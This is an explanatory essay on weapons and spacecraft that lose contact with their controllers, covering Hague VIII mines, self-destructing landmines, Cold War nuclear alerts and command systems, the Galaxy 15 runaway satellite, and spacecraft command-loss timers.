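In the view of Chatham House's experts, the gap is smaller than it looks because the convention has become customary law, which binds states that never joined. *Beyond Hague VIII* (Letts, 2014) lists a broader principle that lawyers have drawn from the treaty and custom, that whoever lays mines must keep some control over them or be able to make them safe if that control is lost. This principle would also cover anchored mines, but it sets no deadline.

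The convention provides no inspections or other way to check compliance. The valve or switch is inside the case, so a sailor who sees a mine floating past can't tell whether it is harmless. If a mine is found still live after two hours, its owner may have ignored the rule or fitted a valve that jammed. The convention does not specify how many failures are acceptable. Article 6 also let countries with older mines convert them "as soon as possible", so a government could keep using old stock and say that conversion was under way.

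The two sides laid about 204,500 mines in the First World War. Bagby concluded that they generally disregarded both mine rules in Article 1 except where following them suited the side laying the mines. Sometimes it did, because a navy has its own reasons to want its stray mines to become harmless. The Germans mined the approaches to their base at Wilhelmshaven so heavily that they could no longer operate from it. Self-interest probably does more than the treaty to make navies follow the rule on stray mines, but it is weakest when a navy lays mines in waters it never expects to use.

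The convention covers only automatic contact mines, so it does not apply to the many later mines that lie on the seabed and react to a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure. Owners can override some of these later mines by switching them off and on with coded sound signals. Bagby had written that a mine with the simplicity of the contact type and the safety of the controlled type was "yet to be found". A sound-controlled mine comes closer, but an enemy could still jam or copy its signal. Chatham House adds that simple moored and floating mines rarely have such controls.

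### Landmines that expire

The next big step came on land, where artillery and aircraft can scatter thousands of landmines over ground that the army laying them may never reach to collect them. UNMAS's *Amended Protocol II* (1996), a treaty on landmines and booby traps, calls these "remotely delivered mines". The protocol took effect in December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996).

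The Hague convention had said only that a mine must become harmless. The protocol's technical annex says how often the mechanism may fail. For remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, at most 10 percent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and at most 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 of them, the limits work out like this:

| Time after laying | Most that the protocol allows | Out of 10,000 |
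|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10% have not destroyed themselves | 1,000 |
| 120 days | 1 in 1,000 still works | 10 |

The second limit is much stricter because each mine needs two mechanisms. One blows the mine up. The other is a back-up called self-deactivation, in which a part the mine needs to work, such as its battery, runs out permanently. If 1,000 mines fail to blow up, the back-up may fail in no more than 10 of them. A flat battery may stop a mine from destroying itself, but it also stops the mine from killing anyone. The old acid-horn mine had no battery that could run flat, which is partly why it could stay dangerous for so long.

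After 120 days, a farmer's field could still hold 1,000 of those mines, 990 of them dead and 10 live. They all look the same, so a clearance team has to treat every one as live.

No one can end the danger early. Even if the two sides agree to a ceasefire on the third day, the mines stay active until their own mechanisms stop them. The countdown starts when the army lays the mine and continues whether or not the army is still in control.

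Under the protocol, anti-personnel mines that soldiers place by hand must either have the same expiry mechanisms or lie in an area that the army fences, marks and watches, and clears before leaving. The second option depends on people staying there. If an enemy attack forces them out, the protocol excuses them from guarding and clearing the field for as long as they cannot do so. The force that takes the ground must then protect civilians as far as feasible, but it may not know where the mines are.

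The rules for remotely delivered mines meant for vehicles are weaker. These mines need self-destruction or a similar mechanism, plus a back-up, only "to the extent feasible". The annex also let states postpone compliance with the reliability limits, and Belarus invoked that clause in 2004, according to Verdragenbank.

The numbers are also hard to check. To be 95 percent confident that no more than 1 mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days, a manufacturer would have to test about 3,000 and find that none still worked. Another government could repeat the test only if it obtained 3,000 of the mines. Still, inspectors can test mines against a numerical limit, which they could not do with the word "harmless" alone. Present rules for autonomous weapons seldom include such limits.

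### The Strait of Hormuz, 2026

The protocol excludes anti-ship mines at sea, so the 1907 convention is still the only treaty written for them. Early in the war that began in February 2026, Iran reportedly used small boats to lay mines in the Strait of Hormuz at night. US officials said that Iran may not have recorded where it put them all and that some may have drifted, according to The Indian Express's *Iran ‘unable to locate’ some mines in Strait of Hormuz*. That account came from Iran's enemy, but Iran itself said it would reopen the strait with "due consideration of technical limitations". Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded*, a legal analysis, argued that Iran had broken the Hague rules. Iran never ratified the convention, so that argument has to rest on customary law. i24NEWS's *US conducted secret four-month mission to clear Iranian mines* (2026) relayed a report of the American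 clearance operation. Axios cited US officials as saying that searchers found more than 200 objects that looked like mines, of which only 11 were real, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Only 11 Out of 200 Mine-Like Objects Found in Hormuz* (2026).

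## Military units cut off from their commanders

A bomber crew or a submarine captain who loses contact with headquarters can stop and ask why, while a mine that breaks loose just does what its springs and valves make it do. During the Cold War, lost contact could mean a broken cable or the start of a nuclear war, and nobody could wait long to find out which.

### The night of 24 November 1961

The Strategic Air Command (SAC) controlled America's nuclear bombers and long-range missiles from an underground headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska. At about five in the morning, a signal board there showed a fault in the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, the radars that scanned the Arctic for Soviet missiles. The duty officers tried to call the air-defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, which relayed the radar data to them, but those lines were dead too, according to *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund,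 1962), the newspaper story that first made the alert public.

Destroying the radars would have been a logical way for the Soviet Union to open an attack, and the crisis over Berlin was at its height. A missile could land within 15 minutes of crossing the Arctic. But American intelligence had seen no preparations for a strike. The only explanation other than an attack was that several duplicated circuits had all failed at once, which was supposed to be impossible.

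Without waiting for an explanation, General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, picked up a red telephone connected to every SAC base and ordered the bombers on alert, already loaded with hydrogen bombs, to taxi to their runways and stand ready. The lines came back after slightly more than four minutes, and the officers learned that nobody had attacked the radars or Colorado Springs. Power let the bombers keep taxiing as a precaution. Twelve and a half minutes after his order, half of SAC's bombers were waiting to take off, and he sent them back to routine alert.

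Later accounts add a step that Fryklund does not mention. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a fact sheet from the American science advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, says that a bomber circling over Thule in Greenland contacted the radar station there and SAC called off the alert. Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War* gives much the same account. The bomber's radio gave SAC a way to reach the radar station outside the normal communication channel.

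The radars had separate lines for most of the way to Omaha. Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official account of the radars, describes two routes from Thule. One ran under the sea to Newfoundland and then by microwave relay through New York, Georgia and Texas. The other, only ten weeks old, bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and continued through Labrador. A second radar site, in Alaska, also had two routes. All four ended at Colorado Springs, where a computer centre passed the data on to Omaha. If a trawler cut the cable off Greenland, Thule could still send data by its other route, but the lines between Colorado Springs and Omaha all ran through one relay station.

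Sources disagree about what went wrong at that station. Phillips blames a motor that overheated. Chiles (2014), in *DEFCON Diaries*, blames a telephone technician's error, and says the event became known as the Black Forest Incident because the station stood on Black Forest Road. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that a single switch failed, and that the telephone company AT&T had assured the government it was providing backup circuits when it was not. The Pentagon refused to give the exact cause in 1962. Phillips is wrong on at least one other detail, because he says SAC also lost a radar in England that did not open until 1963. The three sources agree that one fault in one place cut everything, as does Fryklund, who wrote four months afterwards, when the lines no longer met at any point.

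The officers took the silence so seriously partly because two lines were unlikely to fail at once by chance. Suppose that each line is dead for one minute in 10,000, and that their faults are unrelated. Both lines will then be dead together for one minute in 100 million, or about one minute every 190 years. Suppose also that an officer puts the chance of an attack in any given minute at one in 10 million, or about 5 percent a year. If an attack would certainly cut both lines, two dead lines are ten times as likely to mean an attack as a coincidence.

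If both lines run through a relay station that is down for one minute in 100,000, an accident becomes a hundred times as likely as an attack. The officers in Omaha reasoned well, but they were wrong about how their telephone lines were routed. They also had reason to suspect sabotage because, according to Chiles, American radicals had dynamited three microwave towers in May 1961 and interrupted SAC's alert network.

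The United States also had bomb alarms, sensors near cities and bases that were meant to distinguish a dead line from a nuclear explosion. Phillips describes how command posts saw green for each sensor normally, yellow if it lost contact, and red if it detected a nuclear flash. When a power failure blacked out the north-eastern United States in November 1965, every alarm in the area should have turned yellow, but two in different cities turned red because of circuit faults.

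In January 1968 a bomber that served as Thule's backup radio link caught fire and crashed on the ice near the base with nuclear weapons on board. The weapons' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Phillips points out that if there had been one, the bomb alarm would have shown red while the base and the bomber both went silent, just as in a real attack.

On 23 May 1967 a solar storm disabled three warning radars in what looked like Soviet jamming, and Strategic Air Command prepared additional bombers for launch. Air Force forecasters persuaded the chain of command that the sun was responsible, according to CBS News' *Powerful solar storm triggered 1967 military alert*.

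### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines left their base in the far north for Cuba on 1 October 1962. Each carried one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships and aircraft enforcing a blockade of Cuba hunted the submarines. The ships' crews did not know about the nuclear torpedoes.

Accounts differ on whether the captains could use the torpedoes on their own authority. The National Security Archive (2012), an American research institute, says they had spoken instructions to fire if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the officer guarding the nuclear torpedo on B-130 told the captain that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. If the officer was right, the captains needed a message from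 Moscow when they were least able to receive one.

Sea water absorbs radio waves, so a submarine like B-59 had to come close to the surface and raise an antenna to talk to Moscow, which could reveal it to the aircraft and destroyers overhead. B-59's batteries were running down, and its crew was suffering from the heat in waters the boat was not designed for. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board, said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact Moscow.

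The US Navy wanted the Soviet submarines to surface and identify themselves. It would signal this by dropping four or five practice depth charges, each the size of a hand grenade, and a submarine that heard them was supposed to surface heading east. The Navy set out this procedure in a message on 24 October, which the State Department passed to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, among others. The Soviet captains said in later interviews that they never received it. A crew without the message would have heard only a series of explosions near the hull. John Peterson, an American officer who took part in the hunt, acknowledged in 2002 that the charges might have sounded very different to the men in the submarines.

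The signal could work only if both sides knew the code. The notice went to a ministry in Moscow, and the Americans had no way to check that the captains in the Atlantic knew the code. Something similar happened in 1995, when Norway gave advance notice of a scientific rocket launch that never reached the right people in Russia. Russian radar operators took the rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin retrieved his launch codes before his officers recognised the mistake, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

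According to Orlov, Savitsky, exhausted and furious, ordered the crew of B-59 to make the nuclear torpedo ready on 27 October, while charges were exploding around the submerged boat. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, happened to be aboard. He calmed Savitsky down, and they decided to surface. Burr and Blanton noted in 2002 that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky had given such an order.

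Ten years later one of those commanders, Ryurik Ketov, said that Savitsky had called for the nuclear torpedo. In Ketov's account, reported by the National Security Archive (2022), the worst moment came after the submarine had surfaced that night. Savitsky climbed into the conning tower, the small raised structure on top of the boat, and met searchlights and low-flying aircraft. He thought the war had started and called for an urgent dive and the torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, who was still outside, saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back. The order never reached the torpedo officer. Ketov was on a different submarine, so he must have heard this from somebody else.

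Arkhipov described the night in public only once, at a conference in Moscow in 1997. He spoke of planes passing 20 to 30 metres above the tower, bursts of cannon fire and destroyers cutting across the submarine's path. He said a commander in that position could have dived by instinct, and once the boat was under water nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at it or past it. But within a couple of minutes, he said, it became clear that the fire was passing alongside.

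Arkhipov did not mention his part in the events, and he used the word "nuclear" only when complaining about a newspaper headline. He was angry that the story had come out at all, so his silence is weak evidence that nothing happened.

Arkhipov's account, and Orlov's and Ketov's as the Archive reports them, describe one officer talking another out of a mistake, possibly with help from a blocked stairway. None of them mentions the vote in the popular version, in which three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire, the captain and the political officer voted yes, and Arkhipov alone voted no. Such a vote would mean that the Soviet navy had built a safeguard that worked. B-59 signalled to the Americans to stop their provocations, charged its batteries, and dived and escaped the next day.

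### Always and never

The people who control nuclear weapons want them to work every time they give the order and never at any other time. A designer can make a warehouse cart stop whenever it loses its signal, because an unnecessary stop delays work by only a few minutes. But if a country's nuclear weapons were disabled whenever they lost contact with headquarters, an enemy could disarm them by destroying headquarters first, just as it could disable a controlled minefield by cutting the cables. If losing contact instead authorized the weapons' use, a fault in a relay station could start a war.

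Adding a second channel does not remove the problem. Suppose that a missile base can receive orders over two channels. Each fails to deliver one real order in ten. On any given day, each also has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a false order. The base can act on an order from either channel, or it can insist on both:

| Rule | Real orders missed | False orders obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Act on either channel | 1 in 100 | About one in 14 years |
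| Act only if both agree | 19 in 100 | About one in 270,000 years |

Adding channels can improve both columns, but someone still has to decide how many must agree. The figures also assume that the channels fail independently, and the lines between Colorado Springs and Omaha did not.

### Bombers that turn back

In 1958 the US Air Force worried that it would get too little warning of an attack and that the president would take too long to decide whether to strike back. It planned to launch its bombers on a warning, before that decision was made. Crews flew to a set point on the way to their targets and turned for home unless they received a coded "go" order. President Eisenhower approved the scheme that year under the name "Positive Control", according to the National Security Archive.

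The flight out to that point works like a lease that expires at a set distance instead of a set time. The drawback is that some bombers may never receive the "go" word. The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, which told the country's top commanders about the plan, reported that the word reached 95 percent of the aircraft in tests. At that rate, about one bomber in twenty would have gone home with its bombs in a real war. The Air Force expected to get close to 100 percent with better radios.

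A bomber crew that loses radio contact before the turning point flies home. After the crew has accepted the order to attack and passed that point, a radio failure no longer stops the mission. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* said that crews had to check the order several ways and wait for a further confirmation, and that headquarters could recall them until they dropped their bombs. But a crew with a dead radio would not receive the recall and would fly on to the target. The scheme delays the dangerous part of the flight, which gives everyone more time to discover a mistake.

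Fryklund stressed in his account of the 1961 alert that even if Power had launched the bombers, they would have come back without a further order, and the country's leaders would have had at least two hours to check the alarm. Phillips prints a less comforting story from a reader who said he had been a technician at a bomber base in New York State. He recalled that the first order to arrive told crews to fly straight to their targets without waiting at the turning point, and that a correction came before anyone took off. This is one man's recollection, and neither Fryklund nor the Union of Concerned Scientists reports anything like it.

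Launching the bombers on a false alarm carried some risk, although the Air Force memorandum said it carried none. The Soviet Union might have seen hundreds of bombers taking off and prepared its own forces. American commanders could then have read those preparations as proof that their first alarm was real. Phillips regards this kind of exchange as one of the main ways a war could start by accident.

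According to the same memorandum, missiles could not turn back. The Union of Concerned Scientists says this was still true in 2015, and that the missiles had no self-destruct mechanism for use after a mistaken launch. A self-destruct signal would need its own control channel, and an enemy who gained control of that channel could destroy the whole force by radio.

### Coded locks on weapons

A go-code is an instruction to a crew, and it doesn't physically prevent them from dropping a bomb. By 1961 the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some on allied aircraft. That August President Kennedy asked for urgent measures to strengthen control over the weapons, according to a document summary reposted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. In June 1962 he ordered locks for them.

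Some nuclear weapons have a code lock, which the Americans call a permissive action link. It keeps the weapon's arming circuit open until someone enters the right code. A higher headquarters holds the code and sends it with the order to fire. If communication fails before the code arrives, the soldiers still have the weapon but cannot arm it. The lock also prevents a thief, or an officer acting without orders, from arming the weapon.

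A lock that opens only with a code from headquarters can also stop the owner from using the weapon, if an attack destroys the headquarters before anyone sends the code. For decades the US Navy left such locks off its submarines' missiles because it could not be sure of reaching a submarine at sea. Crews instead had to follow strict procedures that required several people to take part in a launch.

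A lock on a weapon also gives no protection if the people it is meant to stop have the code. In October 1962 the Air Force was hurrying to prepare its first Minuteman missiles, at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. It had no guards to spare for moving the launch equipment and codes from separate storage, so it put everything in the silo. For a time, Phillips writes, one person could have launched an armed missile. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said that the codes for unlocking Minuteman launches had been set to eight zeros for years so that nothing would delay a real order. The Air Force denied this.

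A correct code shows only that the sender has the code. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA, was to signal an imminent Soviet attack by telephoning twice, a minute apart, and only blowing into the receiver. The CIA received that signal on 2 November 1962, but the Soviet police had arrested Penkovsky eleven days earlier, and somebody else was using his channel.

In October 2010 a control centre in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for nearly 45 minutes. An Air Force spokesman said the public was never in danger (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*). The missiles stayed in their silos, as they should when a link fails. Blair was more worried about unauthorised launches. The launch centres could normally detect and cancel an unauthorised attempt to fire, but not during the outage, the Union of Concerned Scientists reports. Investigators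 traced the fault to a circuit card installed incorrectly during routine maintenance.

### Authority given in advance

Pre-delegation deals with the opposite problem, an attack that destroys headquarters before it can send an order or a code. In the late 1950s Eisenhower secretly authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or no means to reach the president. They could then still use their weapons if Washington were destroyed, so an enemy would gain less by striking there first.

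A commander who loses contact with the president can't tell from the dead telephone whether Washington has been destroyed or a motor has overheated in Colorado. Advance orders therefore usually require more than lost contact, such as evidence of nuclear explosions. The commander also can't learn that the government has changed its decision, so the orders may be out of date by the time he follows them.

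As a form of pre-delegation, each new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, saying what they should do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letter stays in a safe on board, and the navy destroys it unopened when the prime minister leaves office. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one of a commander's checks before opening the letter is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air, which makes the station an unplanned heartbeat signal.

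Authority to use weapons can also pass much further down the chain of command than a government intended. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American spy plane strayed over Siberia, and fighters took off from Alaska to escort it home. Phillips writes that the fighters carried nuclear missiles, which any one of the pilots could have fired at his own discretion.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union feared that American missiles could kill its leaders within minutes. In the 1980s it built Perimeter, a system that could order a nuclear counterattack after their deaths. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand.

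Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on the Perimeter nuclear command system, described how it was supposed to operate. In a crisis, the leadership would switch it on. Sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as light, radiation and ground shocks. If they detected these signs, the system would check whether its links to the military's General Staff still worked. If they did, the system would wait, because somebody senior could still decide what to do. If the links had failed, authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, who could launch rockets carrying radio transmitters in place of warheads. As these rockets flew across the country, they would broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

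Perimeter is fail-deadly, but a loss of communication alone does not trigger it. The leadership must also have switched it on beforehand, and the system must detect nuclear explosions. Yarynich said that even then, people in the bunker still had to act. Other accounts describe Perimeter as fully automatic. Soviet designers considered full automation, and secrecy makes it hard to be certain what the final version could do. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service.

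Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who sees a radar warning has only a few minutes to launch his missiles before they might be destroyed. If he trusts that a counterattack will follow even if he is killed, he can wait to see whether the warning is false. This is an advantage, but it depends on sensors that can recognise a nuclear attack. During the 1965 blackout, the American bomb alarm system had dead lines and also reported explosions that had not happened. Perimeter's remaining protection against such a coincidence is the officers in its underground bunker, who would have no one to consult.

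### Machines and people in isolation

The people in these cases sometimes made better decisions than their instructions called for. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite reported that five American missiles were on their way. The satellite appeared to be working properly, and procedures required the officer on duty to report an attack. He told his commanders it was a false alarm before he could confirm this, partly because he did not believe the United States would start a war with only five missiles. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

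Engineers could now program that officer's reasoning into a machine as a rule that small attacks are suspicious. But they would have to think of the rule beforehand, because a machine that loses contact with its operator can make only the checks its designers built in. Nobody had told the officer to count the missiles and ask whether the number made sense, or told Arkhipov to look again at the lights before diving.

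People in isolation can also act more harmfully than their instructions require, or faithfully follow a false order. Around midnight on 25 October 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. This triggered alarms at other bases in the area. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm sounded the horn that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the Cuban missile crisis, so they believed a world war had begun. The aircraft were starting down the runway by the time the base had checked with Duluth, and a car raced out from the command centre to signal them to stop.

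Such cases show that a cut-off officer can doubt an order, but they provide little evidence of how often one will. If somebody had fired in 1962, there might be no historians to compare the cases, so counting them can't show that people reliably make the right choice.

Officers under similar pressure can decide differently. As American charges exploded around B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov also ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one, to impress the Communist Party's political officer. He then told his subordinates that he had no intention of using the nuclear torpedo, because the explosion would destroy their own submarine too. Savitsky, on a boat of the same type under similar pressure, may have intended to use his. Two copies of one program would have made the same decision if they had received the same orders and detected the same explosions.

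## Galaxy 15 and spacecraft that stop answering

A satellite has nobody on board to reassess the situation when communication fails, as a submarine officer cut off from headquarters can by looking again at the lights before diving. If the satellite stops accepting commands, nobody can go up and switch it off. It can follow only the instructions its builders stored before launch and any that engineers added while the link still worked.

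### A transmitter that nobody could turn off

Galaxy 15 relayed television to North America for the satellite company Intelsat. It flew in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km above the equator, where a satellite circles the Earth once a day and so stays over the same spot. It stopped responding to commands at 09:48 UTC on 5 April 2010, according to *Space Weather Conditions at the Time of the Galaxy 15 Spacecraft Anomaly* (Denig, Green and colleagues, 2010). It also stopped reporting its condition. But its solar panels still tracked the sun, its antennas still pointed at Earth, and its transmitter stayed on.

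That is roughly what a television company would want during a short fault. The Space Review reported that Intelsat at first did not consider the problem very serious, because customers still had their service. Satellite News (2010) reported that four days after the failure, the company had a spare satellite, Galaxy 12, in place to carry the television traffic. After that, Galaxy 15's television transmitter was only a nuisance.

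The Earth's gravity is slightly uneven, which pulls geostationary satellites east or west of their assigned positions. Controllers normally correct this by commanding short thruster firings. Without these corrections, Galaxy 15 drifted east towards other satellites that used the same frequencies. *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident* (Weeden, 2011), a briefing to a United Nations committee, compared the satellite to an open microphone because it rebroadcast any signal in its band that reached it.

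Intelsat sent Galaxy 15 between 150,000 and 200,000 commands, according to *Attempt to Shut Down Zombie Satellite Galaxy 15 Fails*. None worked, because the fault was in the equipment that had to carry them out. On 3 May the company tried to force the transmitter off by sending stronger signals, meant to make the satellite's power system malfunction. It sent them for only about 30 minutes because signals that strong can endanger nearby spacecraft. The attempt failed, and by then Galaxy 15 was too close to the first neighbouring satellite for another try.

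Intelsat officials said in January 2011 that an electrostatic discharge, a spark from built-up electric charge, had upset the satellite's software, SpaceNews reported. They ruled out solar activity, which early reports had blamed. The sun may still have contributed indirectly. Solar disturbances cause geomagnetic storms, and Joseph Minow, a NASA specialist in space environments who has discussed Galaxy 15 as a case of charging, says energetic electrons build up in geostationary orbit during these storms.

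### Getting past the neighbours

The first satellite in Galaxy 15's path was AMC-11, which belonged to a competitor, SES, and carried American cable channels. When Galaxy 15 was close to AMC-11, it would catch the edge of the beam carrying programmes up from a ground station and send down a second copy on the same frequency. A receiving dish pointed at AMC-11 would pick up both copies.

Operators could not stop Galaxy 15 from transmitting, but they could reduce the signals it picked up and repeated. SES's customers sent their programmes up through a 19-metre antenna that Intelsat owned in Maryland, because a bigger dish makes a narrower beam, which spills less signal onto neighbouring satellites. As a rule of thumb, the width of a beam in degrees is 70 times the wavelength divided by the width of the dish. At a wavelength of 5 centimetres, typical for these uplinks, a 6-metre dish has a beam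 about 0.6 degrees wide, and a 19-metre dish has a beam less than 0.2 degrees wide. When Galaxy 15 passed near one of Intelsat's own satellites, Intelsat could also make the healthy satellite more sensitive and then transmit to it at lower power, Satellite News reported.

SES also had AMC-11 drift east at the same speed as Galaxy 15, to keep some distance between them, and sent a new satellite, SES-1, to the other side of Galaxy 15. Customers could stay with AMC-11 or point their antennas at SES-1.

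Galaxy 15 made 15 such passes before the end of the year, two of them within 0.4 degrees of another satellite. *AMOS Galaxy 15 Satellite Observations and Analysis* (Hall, 2011) reports that the drift forced several satellites to manoeuvre to avoid a collision, but *Build-up of static electricity turned satellite into zombie* (Clark, 2011) reports that there was never any threat of one. Clark's account seems more likely, since 0.4 degrees at that height is nearly 300 km.

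The damage was small. Weeden's briefing records a short interruption on 6 December in the satellite data that SES-1 relayed to the US National Weather Service. Galaxy 15 also carried a navigation transmitter for the FAA, and air traffic in Alaska lost that service as the satellite drifted out of position. Intelsat guessed that the incident had cost it less than $1 million in engineers' time and antenna use.

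The operators had some advantages that the owner of a runaway truck would not. Galaxy 15 moved slowly along a predictable path, and the operators had about seven weeks to prepare for the first pass. They could also still command every other satellite involved.

### The flat battery

Galaxy 15 kept itself pointed at Earth with reaction wheels, which turn the satellite one way by spinning the other. Small outside forces, such as the pressure of sunlight, gradually make the wheels spin faster. Controllers slow them from time to time by commanding the thrusters to fire, but that command could no longer get through. Intelsat's engineers therefore expected the wheels to reach their top speed eventually. The satellite would then lose its orientation, its solar panels would turn away from the sun, and the battery would run down. Losing power would restart the command unit, which might clear the fault.

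They were right about this but could not say when it would happen. Early estimates ranged from late July to early September, and a later one was 28 November to 29 December. Physics Today's *Runaway satellite poses threat to other satellites’ broadcasting ability* (2010) attributed the delay to the time the satellite spent in the Earth's shadow, which slowed the build-up in the wheels.

On 17 December at 08:23 UTC the satellite lost its lock on Earth, and its transmitters soon shut down for lack of power. The battery took another six days to drain. Hall, citing Intelsat's director of satellite engineering, explains that the wheels were probably overloaded for only half of each daily orbit, so the satellite tumbled for 12 hours, then steadied and partly recharged for the next 12. Nobody observed this cycle directly, but it fits the delay. On 23 December the battery was empty and the command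 unit reset "as it was designed to do", according to an Intelsat statement reproduced in SpaceRef's *Galaxy 15 Status Update*. Shortly afterwards the satellite began accepting commands.

Galaxy 15 had a stored remedy for a jammed command unit, but it started only when the power failed, which took 262 days. In October 2010, while the satellite was still adrift, Intelsat sent Galaxy 15's sister satellites new software that turns off the communications payload after 21 days without commands. The software works like a lease, in that permission to transmit expires unless commands keep arriving. With it, Galaxy 15 would have stopped transmitting on 26 April, almost a month before it reached AMC-11, provided the timer ran on a part of the satellite that still worked after the discharge.

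### How a command-loss timer works

For decades, space probes had carried a more elaborate version of the watchdog that stops a factory cart. Stopping would not help a probe, so its command-loss timer starts an attempt to repair the link.

Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, describes the timer on Cassini, which orbited Saturn. It counted down once a second from a starting value of several days, and every command from Earth set it back to the start. If it reached zero, the software treated the silence as a sign that the spacecraft could no longer receive, and worked through a stored list:

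1. It switched to a backup oscillator, which sets the radio's frequency, and went into safe mode. That meant turning off everything inessential, pointing the main antenna at the sun and setting the radio to a state that the engineers knew in advance. Then it waited 15 hours for a command.
2. It swapped radio components for their spares in stages, and waited five to seven hours after each stage.
3. After about five days and 20 hours it handed over to the second main computer, which started the list again.

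The waits were long because a signal took about three hours to travel from Earth to Saturn and back, and engineers needed time to send a command for each new arrangement. They also had to know the list of arrangements, since a command suited to one might not reach the spacecraft in the next. When a command did get through, the procedure ended and left the spacecraft in the arrangement that had worked.

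The designers had to assume a fault on board because that was the only kind the spacecraft could fix. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* lists other causes of silence, including a broken antenna on the ground, radio interference and a mistaken command that turns off the receiver. Swapping parts on the spacecraft will not fix a broken ground antenna, though it may do no harm.

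Cassini's other fault responses shut themselves off after their last step, so that a false alarm could not keep them running forever. Only the command-loss response repeated without limit. That makes sense, because any command from Earth would end a false alarm, and if no command could get through, there was no better option than to keep trying.

### Voyager 2, July and August 2023

Voyager 2 left Earth in 1977 and is now in interstellar space. On 21 July 2023, its controllers sent a series of planned commands that accidentally turned its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. This cut communication in both directions while the spacecraft was 19.9 billion km away, according to NASA JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023).

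The spacecraft also has a small antenna with a beam wide enough to tolerate the error. But Ludwig and Taylor explain in *Voyager Telecommunications* that this antenna had been too weak for emergencies since the 1980s. Voyager 2 is also so far south that only one of NASA's three deep-space stations, the one at Canberra, can reach it.

On 1 August NASA announced that several antennas together had picked up Voyager 2's carrier signal, the plain radio tone on which a spacecraft sends its data. The signal was too faint to carry data, but it showed that the spacecraft was still working. The Canberra station then sent Voyager 2 an unusually strong command, which NASA called a "shout", to turn its antenna back. The command and the reply each took 18.5 hours to travel. Data began to arrive at 12:29 a.m. Eastern time on 4 August.

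The beam-width rule suggests why a shout could reach Voyager when no data could get out. Voyager's main dish is 3.66 metres across. It receives at a wavelength of about 14 centimetres, which gives a beam roughly 2.7 degrees wide, but transmits at about 3.6 centimetres, which gives a beam of only 0.7 degrees. With the dish 2 degrees off, Earth was on the fringe of the receiving beam and well outside the transmitting one. A stronger signal from the ground could make up for the poor reception, but nobody could make Voyager's transmitter much stronger.

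If the shout had failed, the team would have waited until 15 October, when Voyager 2 was next due to reset its orientation. The spacecraft is programmed to do this several times a year, on a schedule separate from its command-loss timer. The reset did not depend on detecting a fault, so it would have worked even if the software had wrongly registered everything as normal. The shout restored contact after two weeks, while waiting for the reset would have taken more than twelve.

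The Voyagers also carry instructions in case they permanently lose the ability to receive commands. *Voyager 30 Year Plan*, the project's long-term plan, describes a stored "Backup Mission Load" that would keep a spacecraft operating in that situation. The stakes of this pre-delegation are very low, because the worst the spacecraft could do is send back uninteresting data.

### How long to wait

As with the warehouse cart, a shorter timer reacts sooner but gives more false alarms. In April 1978, Voyager 2's controllers let a week pass without sending it a command. Its timer ran out, and the spacecraft switched from a working receiver to the spare, which had a faulty capacitor that kept it from following changes in a signal's frequency. The spacecraft later switched back to the first receiver, which soon failed permanently. Voyager 2 has used the damaged spare ever since, with special procedures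 for every command, and its controllers now send a command every week to reset the timer.

A spacecraft's distance sets a minimum length for its timer. If a weekly command fails to reach Voyager 2, engineers find out 18.5 hours after it was due to arrive, when they receive no confirmation, and a repeat takes another 18.5 hours to get there. A timer that leaves room for one repeat therefore has to run for at least eight and a half days.

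The right timer length can also change during a mission. NASA launched two spacecraft called STEREO in 2006 to study the sun for two years. Each had a timer that restarted the spacecraft after 72 hours without a command, and nobody could change that setting, according to Cowing (2015), in *Reviving STEREO-B*. Three days was reasonable for a craft in daily contact with Earth. But both craft lasted so long that they drifted to the far side of the sun, which would block communication for about three months and cause each craft to restart about 30 times even if nothing was wrong.

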